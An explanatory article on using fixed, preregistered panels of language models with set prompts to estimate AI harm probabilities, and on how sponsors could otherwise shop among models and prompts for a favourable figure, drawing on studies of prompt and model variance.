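# Preregistered panels of AI assessors: fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting a pooled estimate

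## What is a fixed panel of AI assessors, and what is it meant to prevent?

A fixed panel of AI assessors is a procedure for estimating the probability of a harm. Someone publicly records a choice of several language models and the exact prompts (the instructions and question that each model receives) before running any of them. They then run all the models and publish a single figure computed from all the answers, often the median. The procedure is meant to stop a party with a stake in the result from trying many models and wordings and publishing only the answer it likes.

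Selective reporting is easy with language models because they are quick and cheap to query and their answers differ. A panel of human experts takes weeks to recruit and question, so few organisations could convene ten panels and report only one. In an afternoon, a company can put one question to five models in four wordings, look over the twenty probabilities, and report only the one it prefers.

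An *assessor* is one language model with one prompt and fixed settings, asked for a probability. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The same model with a different prompt counts as a different assessor. The *sponsor* is the party that commissions an assessment and prefers some answers to others. A developer that wants to release a product would usually prefer a low estimate of its dangers, while a competitor or a campaign group might prefer a high one. *Shopping* is trying several assessors or panels and reporting the one whose answer suits the sponsor.

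Shopping is closely related to p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then reporting only that analysis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, imagine a researcher who wants to show that an intervention makes people eat less, and who has a language model judge this from food diaries. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords the instructions, changes the output format and adjusts the temperature until one configuration gives the desired finding, then reports that one. A reader who reruns the published configuration may well get the same result. Replication therefore does little against shopping, because it doesn't reveal how many other configurations the researcher tried.

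The *eligible set* is all the assessors that someone could defensibly choose for a question. The *panel* is the group chosen from that set, and all of their answers count. A *pooling rule* is the formula that combines those answers into one probability, the *pooled estimate*. If the rule is the median, answers of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20% give a pooled estimate of 5%, and they would still give 5% if the highest answer were 60%. *Preregistration* is a public, time-stamped record of the procedure, made before the assessors answer.

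### An invented example

Suppose a developer must publish the probability that its new AI system will cause a specified serious incident within 12 months. This example and its numbers are invented. Five language models are good enough for the task, and four prompts are reasonable: a plain question, one that asks for base rates first, one that asks for arguments on both sides, and one that tells the model to answer as an experienced forecaster. Pairing each model with each prompt gives an eligible set of 20 assessors.

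Their answers centre on 5% but vary a good deal, and *log-odds* are the natural scale for describing that variation. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has about −2.94, and 1% has about −4.60. Near zero, this scale is more informative than percentage points. A fall from 5% to 1% cuts the stated risk to a fifth and changes the log-odds by 1.65, while a move from 50% to 54%, also four points, changes them by only 0.16.

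In the example, the log-odds of the 20 answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the answers are between 2.3% and 10.5%, and occasionally one is near 1% or 20%. A developer that ran all 20 and published only the lowest could expect to report a little over 1%.

Five per cent is only the centre of the answers in this example, and nobody knows the true probability. A fixed panel addresses the distortion that comes from selecting among answers, but it cannot correct an error that all the answers share. If all 20 assessors understate the danger, any panel drawn from them will too.

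### Fixing the procedure and counting every answer

The proposal combines two safeguards that could be used separately: fixing the procedure before the run and including every answer in the published figure.

A developer could preregister a single assessor, run it once and publish the result, with no pooling. If it chose the assessor without knowing what figure it would give, it would gain nothing by selection, and over many such exercises its figures would centre where the eligible set does. But each published figure would be one draw from a wide spread. Two equally honest developers with identical systems could publish 2.3% and 10.5% because they happened to register different assessors, and a reader could not tell that the systems were the same.

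Our developer may also have known the results before choosing an assessor. Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration protects ordinary studies because the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits to a plan, whereas anyone can run a released language model at any time, as often as they like. The developer could run all 20 assessors privately on Monday, register the one with the lowest result on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. The registration's time stamp would be genuine, but it would give no protection against choosing an assessor for its result.

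If the panel isn't registered in advance, the developer can run all 20 assessors, keep the five lowest answers, call those five its panel and publish their median, which would typically be about 2%. This is less extreme than the single lowest answer, but it may mislead readers more, because five assessors in rough agreement look like a consensus. Taking the median limits the effect of one wild answer among the five, but it doesn't correct for the developer having picked all five because they were low.

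With both safeguards, the developer names five assessors before seeing their answers, and all five answers count. The median then centres on 5% and falls between roughly 3.3% and 7.5% about two thirds of the time, a narrower range than a single blind choice gives. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which overstates the panel's precision because two assessors that share a model will tend to err in the same direction.

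Someone still has to choose the five models and write the question, and much of the dispute over fixed panels is about whether a sponsor can make those choices in a way that gets the result it wants.

### Language models in published risk assessments

Researchers have already used language models in place of human experts to estimate risks, because suitable experts are scarce. The most extensive example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and outside collaborators. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The paper examines how these quantities change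 when attackers have AI systems of a given ability.

For one of the nine models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small business, the researchers put the questions to human experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written rationale, and the process took weeks or months. All nine models together needed thousands of values, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer as five different cybersecurity experts. The researchers chose both the language model and the five personas. One human expert then checked the values for implausible ones.

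Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe more of the choices behind the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They had an older Claude model write five expert profiles, set the temperature at 1.0 to encourage variety and took the arithmetic mean of the five answers. They used five profiles because fifty, the number in an earlier project, would have cost too much across so many estimates. Each of these choices is defensible, as are several alternatives to it.

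The choice of estimator affected the estimated risk. On the ransomware model, which used both human experts and a language model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Together, these differences could make the human experts' figures for the added risk more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues warn that the language model's totals may be too low and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A developer who wanted a low risk figure would have had reason to prefer the language model.

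A second example, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, gave language models the roles of both experts and mediator. They selected the models and wrote or adapted the personas, five to a panel. To test the method, they had panels predict how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the real scores were available. With the two leading models they used, the correlation between predicted and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. This is decent evidence that the method can produce sensible estimates from good information, though benchmark scores are easier to predict than the behaviour of criminals.

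Lorenz and Fritz count it as a strength that anyone can rerun such a panel cheaply, and one episode in their study supports this. When they repeated the ransomware exercise, both of their panels gave oddly low figures for the ransom. They read the models' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. Most panellists had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After they reworded the question and ran it again, one panel's figures came within 6% of the human median. The correction was sound, and they disclosed it. But a sponsor could look for ambiguities only when it disliked the answer, and each correction, taken alone, would look just as reasonable.

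The sponsor's position is clearest in a proposal about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Developers write these about their own systems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggested that a panel of language models supply some of the probabilities in the argument. Their panel had 50 simulated experts, all run on one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. They set the temperature at 1.5, describing it as a free parameter, and gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds. They recommended the approach partly because outsiders could reproduce it, which is seldom possible with human judgement. Reproducibility is useful, but as the food-diary example suggests, it does not show whether the developer tried other settings first.

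There is no sign that any of these research teams chose models or prompts to get a particular result. They made their choices as researchers usually do, partly for good reasons and partly for convenience, and published them. A sponsor would face the same choices but would prefer a particular result.

### Why a slanted risk estimate can pass unnoticed

In many fields, a forecaster who deliberately skews their forecasts gets caught. Weather forecasts can be checked the next day, and a forecaster who issues thousands of them builds up a record. The usual measure of such a record is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey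 of the field, classes the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

When an event is rare, a forecast that understates the risk will usually score better in a single year than an honest one. Suppose that the true probability in the invented example is 5% and the developer publishes 1%. There is a 95% chance that the year passes without an incident, in which case the slanted forecast scores 0.0001 and an honest 5% would have scored 0.0025 (lower is better). The honest forecast does better only over a long series, and even then only slightly, with an expected score of 0.0475 against 0.0491. Twenty comparable forecasts would be weak evidence of which probability was right. If the true risk were 5% each time, one incident would occur on average, but even if it were 1%, the chance of at least one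 incident would be about 18%.

Many risk questions lack even this much. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish forecasts of events that will eventually happen or fail to happen from estimates of conditional rates, such as the probability that an attacker with certain skills gets past certain defences. One successful attack is compatible with almost any such rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. Waiting for them to occur would defeat the purpose of the models.

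Jackson and colleagues also point out that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems as modest. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by state-of-the-art methods, but it does not define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. They also warn that estimates from language models are open to bias and possibly to manipulation. A developer therefore has a motive to understate the risk and wide latitude in how to estimate it, and events are unlikely to contradict the result. Outsiders who want to detect a biased estimate will mostly have to examine how the developer produced it, including the answers it received and did not publish.

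## How much does an estimate change with the model, the prompt and the random draw?

A developer can shop among answers only to the extent that they differ. In the invented example, the 20 assessors' answers had a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models and some from differences between the prompts. The rest is *sampling variance*, the spread of answers when the same model gets the same prompt repeatedly. For example, a model may answer 4% in one run and 7% in the next. *Prompt sensitivity* is the change in a model's answer when the prompt changes but the question does not. It excludes the effect of asking about a different event, such as a fatal incident instead of any incident, because that changes the question.

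### Splitting the variance into three parts

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance in the example is 0.64. Suppose that 0.30 of this comes from the model, 0.16 from the prompt and 0.18 from the random draw (these figures are invented too):

variance of one answer = V(model) + V(prompt) + V(draw) = 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.64

Now suppose that someone runs a single assessor k times and averages the log-odds. The model and the prompt push all k answers by the same amount, so averaging leaves their parts untouched. The random deviations differ from run to run and partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum has variance k × V(draw). Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves V(draw)/k:

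variance of the average of k runs = V(model) + V(prompt) + V(draw)/k

Averaging ten repeats lowers the variance from 0.64 to 0.478, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.462. The standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.69 and then to 0.68, and further repeats barely reduce it. Running the assessor a thousand times would show almost exactly what it answers on average, but very little about what the other defensible assessors answer.

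According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over prompts and repeats reduces the variance from each. But researchers can reduce the effect of the model or the temperature only by averaging over several models or temperatures. The table applies this general rule to the example, with four ways to allocate 20 runs.

| Use of the 20 runs | Model part | Prompt part | Draw part | Standard deviation | Range holding two thirds of results |
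|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, 20 repeats | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.68 | 2.6% to 9.5% |
| One model, four prompts, 5 repeats each | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 2.8% to 8.7% |
| Five models, one prompt, 4 repeats each | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 3.2% to 7.8% |
| Five models, four prompts, one run per pair | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 3.6% to 6.8% |

All four plans cost the same and reduce the random part equally. The last one is far more precise because it also averages over models and prompts. The calculation treats the models and prompts as random picks from larger pools and assumes that a given wording affects every model's answer in the same way. In practice, a wording may lower one model's answer and raise another's, which adds another source of variance that repeats cannot reduce. Models also share errors, which averaging does not remove.

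Random variation can also be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. If a researcher gives one model many prompts and runs each prompt once, the variance between the answers in the example will be about 0.34, of which 0.16 comes from the prompts and 0.18 from chance. Averaging ten runs per prompt would reduce the total to about 0.18, close to the true prompt variance. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) derives this inflation and corrects for it with a statistical model. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of robustness to rewording, treats its own prompt figure as an upper bound for the same reason. A claim that a model is very sensitive to prompts therefore means little without the number of runs per prompt.

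### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. If two tokens have scores one point apart, the odds in favour of the higher one are 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at 0.5. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. An early token can determine whether the model starts from a base rate or from a vivid recent incident, and the final percentage may depend on that starting point.

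In theory a temperature of zero removes the randomness, but in practice some remains. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), citing work from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that models as companies now run them are often not guaranteed to give identical answers at this setting. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the model picks, and two runs of the same prompt then diverge from that point.

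An answer that is repeatable at a temperature of zero is not necessarily typical. The model produces only one of the many texts it could have written, and the percentage in that text may be far from the average of a hundred random runs.

Assessors that search the web add another source of variation, because two runs of the same prompt may retrieve different articles, especially if they are a month apart. Eliseev and Seleznev note that search can give a forecasting model missing context, but can also introduce new biases if the researcher sets it up carelessly. Giving every assessor the same evidence packet (the documents and data that accompany the question) removes the variation from search, but someone then has to choose the documents.

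### How large the random part is

The most useful measurements for a panel come from a study of central-bank announcements. Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 financial traders who read the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference and forecast three interest rates. He wanted to see whether disagreement among the 30 forecasts predicted how much markets would move afterwards. He ran the simulation ten times for each of 293 press conferences, at a temperature of 1.

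Collodel reports the results as reliability, the share of the variance that reflects real differences between press conferences. For a single run, reliability lay between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, noise accounts for as much of the variance as real differences do, and at 0.1 it accounts for nine times as much. Averaging ten runs raised reliability to about 0.75, so repeats were well worthwhile here, but further runs added little. These figures may not carry over to risk estimates, because a measure of disagreement among simulated traders may be noisier than a plain probability.

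Collodel also chose the temperature carefully, because values of about 1.5 and above produced implausible extremes in his set-up. Barrett and colleagues used 1.5 for their simulated safety experts, though with a different model.

He then wrote 15 versions of the prompt, ten with trivial changes such as "investment choice" for "trading decision" and five with more substantial rewording, and ran them on 30 of the press conferences. Reliability across prompts was 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55 for the three interest rates. When he compared Gemini with a small OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the full set, reliability was 0.50, 0.47 and 0.41. The noise variance was between half and four fifths of the signal variance when the prompt changed, and between one and one and a half times the signal variance when the model changed.

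These figures suggest that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt, but they don't cleanly separate the effects of model, prompt and random draw. Collodel ran each prompt and each model only once per press conference, so both sets of figures include random noise, as he acknowledges. Reliability across prompts should therefore be no higher than the reliability of a single run with one prompt, but it is higher. The most likely reason is that the 30 press conferences in the prompt test differed from the full set. Subtracting one of these figures from another therefore wouldn't reliably isolate any one effect.

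### Prompts and forecasts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of how prompts affect probability forecasts, reported in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. Their control prompt was a request for a percentage in a fixed format. Each of 37 other prompts changed one thing, for instance by telling the model to begin with base rates, assigning it the role of an expert forecaster, offering it a tip or showing it examples. They set the temperature to zero.

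The mean forecast changed little with the prompt. It was 45.3% with the control prompt and ranged from 42.7% to 47.9% with the others. Assigning the model an expert role also gave 45.3%. Including examples raised the mean to 47.2%, and telling the model to start from base rates lowered it to 42.8%.

Those averages miss some of the prompts' effect, because the prompts also changed how far forecasts lay from 50%. The typical distance was 13.4 points with the control prompt, 19.9 points with a prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning and 11.9 points with one that warned against anchoring on a first guess. When forecasts lie on both sides of 50%, a prompt that moves them further from 50% raises some and lowers others, so the mean hardly changes. Estimates for rare harms are nearly all below 50%, so such a prompt might push most of them down. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this, and most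 of their models' forecasts were close to 50%.

The models' average Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy and are better when lower, ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. Compared with the control, the best prompt lowered the score by 0.014 and the worst raised it by 0.033. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the 37 prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. One was the Bayesian prompt, and the other told the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one. A second study added combined prompts, prompts from other researchers and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt that reliably helped.

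The choice of prompt still matters, because the prompts produce different estimates even though 35 of the 37 are about equally accurate, as far as 100 questions can show. A sponsor can therefore pick whichever of the 35 gives the estimate it wants and defend that choice, and a critic has no grounds of accuracy for preferring another.

Collodel found a larger shift in level when he added market figures from around the three previous press conferences to his prompt. The two prompts ranked the press conferences similarly, with a correlation above 0.7, but the original prompt overstated market movements and the added figures largely corrected this. For the ten-year interest rate, the average error in level fell from 0.062 percentage points to 0.007. For the two-year rate, an overstatement of 0.020 became an understatement of 0.018. Here the examples were real data and improved the estimates,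 but they also show that examples can shift the level of every answer without changing the ranking much. A test of whether an assessor ranks risks sensibly would not detect such a shift.

### Details that should not matter

Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, found that changing the date in a prompt can change a model's forecast. They gave a model figures for the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. They told it to use no knowledge of the world after a cutoff three years before the date of the figures. One version of the prompt gave the figures' true date, such as May 2005, and the other dated the same figures to 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times.

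They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 on three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 100 runs of each version at a temperature of 0.7. All three models failed for all three quantities, and they failed again when the cutoff was the date of the figures itself. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, every model forecast lower values under the true date than under the false one, mostly because it took the true date as the start of a recession. The 100 runs reduced the random variance to a hundredth but did not reduce the effect of the date.

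A model might fail because it uses knowledge it was told to ignore, or because it reacts to dates. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for various future dates, about which the models could know nothing, and found mostly much smaller differences. One exception was that Qwen3's growth forecasts sometimes depended on the month of the imaginary date, although the question was about growth over a full year and the season should have been irrelevant.

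For a real risk question, the prompt should include the true date, and the model should use what it knows. The finding still matters for panels because it shows that an apparently neutral detail can bring in a set of associations. The name of a company or product might do the same.

### Why rewording changes the output, and whether the effect is real

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and transforms it in a series of layers. Call the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning h₀ and h₁. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the next token is roughly the gradient (how steeply the output responds to changes in the vector) multiplied by the difference h₁ − h₀. It follows that

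|change in log probability| ≤ (size of gradient) × (distance between h₀ and h₁)

In the language models that Liu and Chu examined, the distance between prompts of the same meaning grew through the layers. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, it rose from near zero in the first layer to about 70. If the layers drew such prompts together, much as an image classifier does with pictures of the same kind of object, the right-hand side would shrink towards zero and the outputs would have to agree.

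A high upper limit means that a large change is possible, but one may not occur. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell, which is better evidence that the distance is a cause. Typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. In most of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the raw output scores than the question did. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some dated from 2019. The work also uses next-token probabilities, which differ from a model's stated probability that an event will happen.

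The main objection to that last point comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers have often mistaken a fault in their scoring for a fault in the models. Many tests compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", or look for an exact string of words, and so mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six standard tests with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both in the usual way and with another language model as judge. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Human markers largely agreed with the judge.

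This strong result is a reason to doubt large figures for prompt sensitivity that rest on token probabilities, but it is weaker evidence against differences in stated forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues asked for a percentage in plain text, which leaves little for a scorer to misread. Correctness is also a coarse measure, because a model whose confidence in the right option falls from 95% to 60% is still correct, whereas the same fall in a risk estimate would be a substantial change. Even when humans marked the answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions. The figure was 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 86% on the school science questions.

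Work closer to forecasting shows some stability. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had GPT-4o read people's explanations for their forecasts and score each one from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning. Under six variations of the prompt, GPT-4o repeated its original score in 82.0% to 95.3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 86.0% to 92.8%. A typical explanation showed only about 11 of the 60 patterns, so much of this agreement consists of zeros that were unlikely to change under any prompt. Agreement fell much further, to 59.6% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Gemini, when the models scored each pattern in a separate request instead of all 60 together. Probability estimates could vary more than these scores, which can take only three values.

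### Differences between models

Changing the model usually changes the answer at least as much as rewording the prompt. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same explanations, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.65. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same call transcripts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls. The share was 13% for scores of integrity and 4% for scores of how specific the language was. The rest came from the models, either because one scored consistently higher than another or because they disagreed about particular calls.

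*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) estimates all three sources of variation together, though for creative writing rather than forecasts. For originality, the model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36% and the random draw for 11%. For fluency, the figures were 51%, 4% and 34%. The model was the largest source for both measures, but the prompt's share differed so much between them that it would be unwise to design a panel using proportions from a different task.

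Schoenegger and colleagues found that the overall distribution of forecasts differed little from one model to another. Models can still disagree widely on individual questions, since two models with the same average forecast can give 3% and 12% for the same event. A sponsor with only one question to answer can exploit the disagreement on that question.

### Whether newer models vary less

By October 2026 all the models in these forecasting experiments had successors. Schoenegger and colleagues used models from 2024. Collodel used models from 2025, as did Eliseev and Seleznev, who saved time by choosing models that answer without reasoning at length first. None of the three studies tests successive generations of models on the same questions, so they cannot show whether the spread is narrowing.

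Hua and colleagues give some reason to expect more stable responses on questions with a known answer, since a model that always answers correctly gives the same answer each time. A question about a serious incident in the next 12 months has no known answer, so two capable models, or two runs of one model, can give different weight to the same considerations and both produce reasonable estimates.

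A developer could measure the spread for its own question by, for example, running five models ten times on each of four prompts. These 200 runs would take little compute and would show how much of the variance comes from the model, the prompt and the random draw. If the developer did this before registering its panel, it would also learn which assessors tend to give low estimates.

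## How far can a sponsor move the number by picking one assessor?

Suppose the developer in the invented example has run all 20 assessors and will publish only one answer. How far below 5% that answer can be depends on how many answers there are and how widely they vary.

### The expected gain from selection

Write each assessor's log-odds as c + sZ, where c is the centre of the answers, s is their standard deviation and Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For now, treat the draws as independent. Every assessor has the same c and s, so the lowest answer belongs to the assessor with the lowest Z. If e(n) is the average distance of the lowest of n such draws below zero, then

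expected log-odds of the lowest answer = c − s × e(n)

To find e(n), let F(z) be the probability that one draw falls below z. The probability that all n draws lie above z is (1 − F(z)) to the power n. With 20 draws this equals one half at z = −1.82, so the lowest draw falls below −1.82 half the time. Its average is slightly lower, at −1.87, because the lowest draw is occasionally very low. In the example c is −2.94 and s is 0.8, so the lowest answer has expected log-odds of −2.94 − 0.8 × 1.87 = −4.44, or about 1.2%. By publishing that answer, the developer cuts the published risk by three quarters. A campaign group publishing the highest of the same 20 answers could expect to report 19%.

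The table gives the expected lowest answer for other numbers of assessors and other spreads, always starting from a centre of 5%.

| Assessors tried | e(n) | Lowest answer, s = 0.4 | Lowest answer, s = 0.8 | Lowest answer, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
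| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of tries, since e(n) never exceeds the square root of 2 ln(n), and most of it comes early. At a spread of 0.8, five tries lower the figure to 2.0%, and fifteen more lower it only to 1.2%. The spread, s, matters more because the shift in log-odds is proportional to it, so the sponsor would gain nothing if the assessors all agreed. Five tries at a spread of 0.8 achieve about as much as a hundred at 0.4.

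The 20 answers are not independent, because they come from five models and four prompts. With the variances assumed earlier (0.30 for the model, 0.16 for the prompt and 0.18 for the random draw), pairing the lowest-answering model with the lowest-answering prompt lowers the log-odds by 1.16 × √0.30 + 1.03 × √0.16 = 1.05 on average, which gives 1.8%. If the developer instead picks the lowest of all 20 answers, it can expect a figure between 1.2% and 1.8%. The figure is below 1.8% because this choice also favors answers that the random draw made low, and above 1.2% because that is the figure expected from 20 independent answers with the same spread.

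The sponsor might also avoid the lowest answer because it looks implausible. If the answers were independent, the third lowest of 20 would still be about 2.1%.

### What a rerun reveals

A reader who reruns the published assessor will learn very little about whether the sponsor picked it for its low answer. The answer was low partly because of luck in the random draw, which a rerun will not repeat. In the example, the draw accounts for 0.18 of the total variance of 0.64, so about 72% of the shift persists, and reruns of the assessor that gave 1.2% would centre on about 1.8%. Single runs vary enough around 1.8% that the reader could attribute the difference to chance.

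A careful sponsor could remove even this trace by running every assessor ten times and choosing the one with the lowest average. The sponsor's expected figure would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%, and the result would be almost perfectly reproducible. Reruns do expose a cruder method, in which the sponsor runs one assessor repeatedly until a low answer appears. If that assessor's answers centre on 5%, the lowest of 20 runs would be about 2.3%, but a reader who repeated the run a few times would see figures around 5%.

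A more determined reader could run other models and prompts and find that they all give higher estimates than the published one. This would show that the published estimate is unusual, but not that the developer chose it for being low, since a developer choosing blindly among 20 assessors would pick the lowest one time in 20. The developer could also argue that its prompt was the best one. The same result across several reports would be stronger evidence, because the chance of blindly choosing the lowest of 20 five times in a row is about one in three million. Few developers will publish enough comparable estimates for such a test.

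### Deliberate and accidental errors in text labelling

The largest measurement of how far the choice of assessor can move a result comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human or otherwise known labels. One task was to mark sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could then use the labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

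Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, from small ones with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, 199 in total, taken from earlier studies where possible. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They tested each hypothesis once with the reference labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A combination led to a wrong conclusion if its labels showed a statistically significant difference that the reference labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction.

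The study measured the scope for deliberate distortion by counting how often at least one combination gave a particular wrong result. When the reference labels showed no significant difference, a researcher could produce one for 94.4% of hypotheses by choosing the right combination. When the labels showed a significant difference, a researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion in nearly every case.

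These near-certainties are partly due to the number of tries. Every task had at least 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99% of the time. The results for the seven best models are more informative. With these models alone, a researcher could manufacture a difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide one for 68.1%. Each of the seven gave false positives at a rate of 26% to 30%, so if errors were independent, 35 or more combinations would almost certainly have produced at least one false positive per hypothesis. But about 30% of the hypotheses had none. The errors must have fallen largely on the same hypotheses, which limited how often a researcher could get a false positive by choosing among combinations.

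Baumann and colleagues call errors "accidental" when a researcher picks one reasonable combination without wanting a particular result. They measured the risk of such errors by averaging the false-positive rate with the combined rate of missed and reversed differences. The risk was 31% for GPT-4o, the best model, and about 50% for the smallest models, only slightly better than the 53% for random labels. For some models, it ranged from 5% on detecting humour to over 65% on classifying political ideology. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

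### What reduced the errors

Human labels helped most. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for model labels without statistical correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Baumann and colleagues also tried statistical methods that use a small human-labelled sample to correct for the model's errors. These methods reduced false positives to about the conventional 5%, but could increase the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

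Better models helped less. Moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion lowered the risk from 36.6% to 31.6%. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered it by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. On several tasks, even a model with a labelling accuracy score above 0.93 out of 1 led to wrong conclusions more than half the time.

The style of the prompt (with or without examples, brief or detailed) accounted for less than 1% of the variance in errors that the study's statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15% of the total. A sponsor might still be able to move the number by choosing a prompt, because the study compared broad types of prompt, whereas a sponsor would choose a particular wording for a particular question.

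Restricting the permitted combinations of model and prompt, or requiring the same finding from several of them, helped against deliberate selection. Baumann and colleagues consider manipulation almost undetectable afterwards, so they recommend registering the combinations in advance and reporting every result.

### From labels to probabilities

The 94.4% figure does not carry over to risk estimates, mainly because a significance test turns a continuous result into a yes or a no, so a few changed labels can flip a borderline case. When the reference labels gave a result just short of significance, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Changing the assessor moves a probability along a continuous scale, with no threshold to cross unless a rule sets one.

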